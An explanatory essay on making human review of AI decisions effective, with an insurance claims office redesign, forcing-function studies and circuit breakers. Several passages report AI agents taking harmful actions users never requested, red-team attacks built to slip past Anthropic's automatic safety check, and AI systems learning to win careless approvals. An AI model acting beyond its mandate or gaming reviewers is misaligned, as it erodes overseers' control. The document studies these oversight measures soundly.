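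American stock exchanges automatically slow trading when prices move too fast. Within weeks of the flash crash of 2010, regulators introduced pauses for individual shares, and from 2013 they replaced these with price bands. For most large companies, the exchanges prevent trades at prices more than 5% above or below the average of the previous five minutes. If trading is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchanges pause it for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020.

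The exchange's computers can pause trading before anyone understands why a price is falling. But pauses can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, trading paused nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and traders struggled to price funds while some of the shares inside them weren't trading. Some economists also worry that traders rush to sell as a price nears the limit, because they fear being unable to sell during a pause.

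An insurer can hold payments overnight so that there is time to reconsider and cancel them. If a hold lasts 16 hours and the insurer pays $3 an hour for drying equipment, each hold costs $48. Holds save money overall if they stop a wrong $4,000 payment in more than about one claim in 83. That rate is plausible for floor claims where the plumber hasn't rung back, but holding every claim would probably waste money.

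A cap on volume limits the damage while people find out what is wrong. If agents may settle only ten floor claims an hour instead of 30, they settle 20 rather than 60 in the two hours it takes the plumber to ring back. The cap also delays sound claims, so it should apply only where something has recently changed. Claude Code's limit depends on warning signs instead. According to Anthropic, the agent has to go back to asking the user for approval when an automatic check has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

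Staged release means trying a change on a few cases first. If the intake instruction had applied to a random 5% of claims, the expected loss over 1,000 claims would have been about $5,000 instead of $100,000. However, each of the 25 wrong payments would have had only a one in 20 chance of falling within the trial, so the chance of seeing none of them would have been

0.95²⁵ = 28%

A trial on 20% of claims would cut that chance to 0.4% but raise the expected loss to $20,000. Either trial would fail if nobody opened the photographs, because the payments would look correct on every dashboard.

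### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Reviewers can also do the same work in a different order. A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Doctors have used such features for years, for example checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online workers. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some participants saw its advice at once. The others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The three forcing designs did about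 equally well. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct over all the meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with none, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% without them, so they rejected some good advice as well as bad. For an insurer, the designs are worthwhile if following a wrong proposal costs more than rejecting a right one.

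People found the forcing designs more complex, but average trust and preference did not differ significantly between these and the other designs. People who liked and trusted their design most tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a firm that chooses software by asking users what they prefer may pick one that makes them less careful. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy mental effort clearly benefited from the forcing designs on the full task of choosing both ingredients.

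Later results are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, another had to say what would happen if its most important step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered the what-if question, but no group differed significantly from the people who did neither exercise. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although it didn't clearly reduce errors.

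The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the assumptions group lowest for accuracy, whereas the raw figures rank it highest. The model also reverses the difference between faulty and sound drafts, so the researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI advice introduced into judgements of whether psychiatric patients would be violent. *Who Does What?*, which examines the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can even make people more inclined to accept automated suggestions.

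The claims office should therefore not expect much from a compulsory text box, because reviewers can paste the same reason into every claim. Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the system's answer is more likely to work, because they have to open the photographs to form one. The office can also later compare that view with the system's answer and the final decision. But reviewers then have to do most of the assessment themselves, which they can't do in two minutes.

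### Changing the reviewers' jobs

A reviewer who is made to think about each claim still has a job that consists only of approving. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) draws on decades of research on work design to argue that people need whole tasks, from preparation and planning to execution and control. He says the work should use a range of their skills, bring them into contact with others and give them feedback, and he warns against leaving people only marginal tasks. In the claims office, one person could handle a difficult floor claim from the first phone call to the payment, instead of approving parts of 200 claims.

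Regular work without AI could keep assessors in practice and also make them more watchful. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used the same kind of flight simulation as the earlier studies of complacency, but gave people back the job of monitoring the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of a session. When the automation resumed, these people caught more of its failures. This was a short laboratory session, so it can't show how often an assessor would need to price floors unaided. Rotating assessors between reviewing and work that involves no reviewing could serve the same purpose.

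Reviewers also need the authority to stop the process. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, and the line stops if the team can't fix the fault in time. The claims office could let any reviewer suspend one kind of payment for two hours without asking permission. If a needless stop costs $500 and a real fault would cost $20,000, a reviewer should stop the payments whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is above 2.5%. As with overrides, she is unlikely to stop them if her manager punishes reasonable false alarms.

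Paying or promoting people by volume of work undermines these changes. One developer told Newman and colleagues about a target of merging three changes a week. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping such targets and choosing reviewers who don't gain from an approval. A firm can still judge its reviewers as a group by their results in seeded tests.

### Measures with evidence and measures without

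Mitchell and colleagues sort the available measures into six groups. Their position paper contains no experiments, so evidence for the measures has to come from elsewhere.

| Group | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a view first, delaying the advice, asking about assumptions | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| Decision design | Limits on agents, automatic checks, review in batches | Anthropic tested its own automatic check; Mitchell and colleagues propose batches without a test |
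| Behavioural monitoring | Seeded errors, review times, requests for evidence | Airports use seeded errors; tracking requests for evidence is a new proposal |
| Training and exercises | Work without AI, training in judging AI output | Manual work helped in a flight simulation; consultants did worse after a short training in GPT-4 |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | Breaks helped in vigilance experiments; rotation and shifts are proposals |
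| Role design | Independent reviewers, no volume targets | Larger rewards for right answers reduced overreliance in mazes; independence is a proposal |

None of these results comes from comparing decisions at a firm that introduced a measure with those at a similar firm that didn't. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, and point out that breaks, rotation and audits work even when a reviewer's judgement is already failing. A tired reviewer can, however, click past a question on her screen. This is a good reason to start with schedules and roles, even though researchers have tested them less in this setting than the forcing designs.

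### The case for removing the approval step

If people add little by approving the system's actions, the firm could stop asking them to and let the system act within limits. The people this frees could design those limits, audit results and hear appeals. Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction by replacing most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automatic check.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the software check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both the check and the testers would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the software's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the software missed were apparently harder for people too.

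Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own setting, the flagged sessions aren't typical and an AI model graded the harm.

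Careless approvals can also make the system worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a supplier treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its system to win more of them. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the system learns to produce more output like that. The paper doesn't show that this has happened, but the risk is a reason not to keep an approval step that nobody takes seriously.

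One objection is that an automatic check may share the system's blind spots, especially if the same company built both. A flaw in the software lets the same mistake through every time, whereas ten reviewers would slip up on different claims. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for such flaws with attacks designed to get past its check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. Those figures don't apply to ordinary use, but the exercise supports the other half of the argument for removing approvals, because a few people with two weeks to look for weaknesses found failures that users clicking through prompts would probably have missed.

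Accountability is harder to replace. A named manager can answer for the limits, and a customer can appeal to somebody with the power to change the result. This may give her more than the signature of a reviewer who hadn't read the case. But appeals miss overpayments and many wrong refusals, so an audit also has to cover decisions that nobody has challenged. The auditors need to have assessed enough claims themselves to recognise a bad decision.

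A firm can also remove one approval after another, each for good reasons, until nobody can run the process. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose a warning when the time the automated steps used to take is at least 80% of the time for the whole process, unless a regulator requires a person at any step. That exception is a mistake, because a legally required signature cancels the warning even if the person who signs has forgotten how to do the work.

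The case for removing human review is convincing for claims for cracked hobs and for most of an agent's routine commands. Reviewers catch little in stained-floor claims when they have two minutes for each, but they might catch more with more time. The insurer should find out whether they would before it removes them.

### The claims office, redesigned

The claims system now makes 2,000 proposals a day. The office's ten reviewers each spend six hours a day reviewing, or 3,600 minutes in all. If they read everything, each claim gets 1.8 minutes. If they read 240 claims, each gets 15 minutes, which is enough to study the photographs and ring the plumber.

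Rules select 200 of the 240 claims that people review. Most of these have conflicting documents, and the rest involve large payments, proposed refusals or any mention of wiring. The office draws the other 40 at random from the remaining 1,800 claims, which the system pays without waiting for a review. Reviewers can leave these 40 for a quieter day, so urgent work fills only 50 of their 60 hours.

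Suppose the system makes 100 errors a day, and 60 of them are among the 200 selected claims. Suppose also that reviewers catch 20% of errors when they spend 1.8 minutes on each claim and 80% when they spend 15 minutes.

| | Read all 2,000 | Select 200 before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the claims they read | 100 | 60 |
| Errors they catch | 20 | 48 |
| Errors that remain | 80 | 52 |

The result depends on how well the rules select claims. If they did no better than chance, the 200 claims would contain ten errors and reviewers would catch eight, fewer than by skimming everything. To match skimming, the selected claims must contain at least 25 of the day's 100 errors. Before relying on this, the office should measure both catch rates by planting known errors, and count the correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones.

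For each selected claim, the reviewer writes down the likely cause before the system's answer appears. She has the other two hours of her working day for pricing some floors without AI and for the Thursday meeting, where assessors discuss patterns and propose rule changes. If more than 200 claims qualify in a day, the extra ones wait or the manager finds more reviewers, but nobody may shorten the 15 minutes to clear the queue.

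Nobody reads the other 1,760 claims. At the assumed error rate, they contain about 39 errors a day, which cost $78,000 if each costs $2,000. The insurer accepts that loss because skimming would leave more errors in total. It also accepts a small chance of a much worse error, such as the system failing to detect that a leak has reached wiring. A random sample is unlikely to find anything that rare.

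The organisation can use the sample to estimate the ordinary error rate. In 20 working days, reviewers check 800 claims. If they find 14 errors and their catch rate is 80%, the sample probably contained about 17 or 18, an error rate of 2.2%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 1.3% to 3.7%, or between 23 and 65 errors a day among the claims that nobody reads. Reviewers shouldn't know which of their claims came from the sample, or they may take less care over them.

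The sample gives only a slow warning when something changes. If the intake manager gave her instruction again, the system would wrongly pay another 50 claims a day. Reviewers would find an average of 1.5 errors a day in the sample instead of 0.7, and might need two weeks to be confident that the rate had risen. By then the office would have made about 500 wrong payments, worth $2 million. But the number of claims the rules select would fall from 200 to about 80 on the first day. If the office set a band around that number, like the ones around share prices, the drop could trigger a hold on all burst-pipe payments until somebody had found out where the other 120 claims went.
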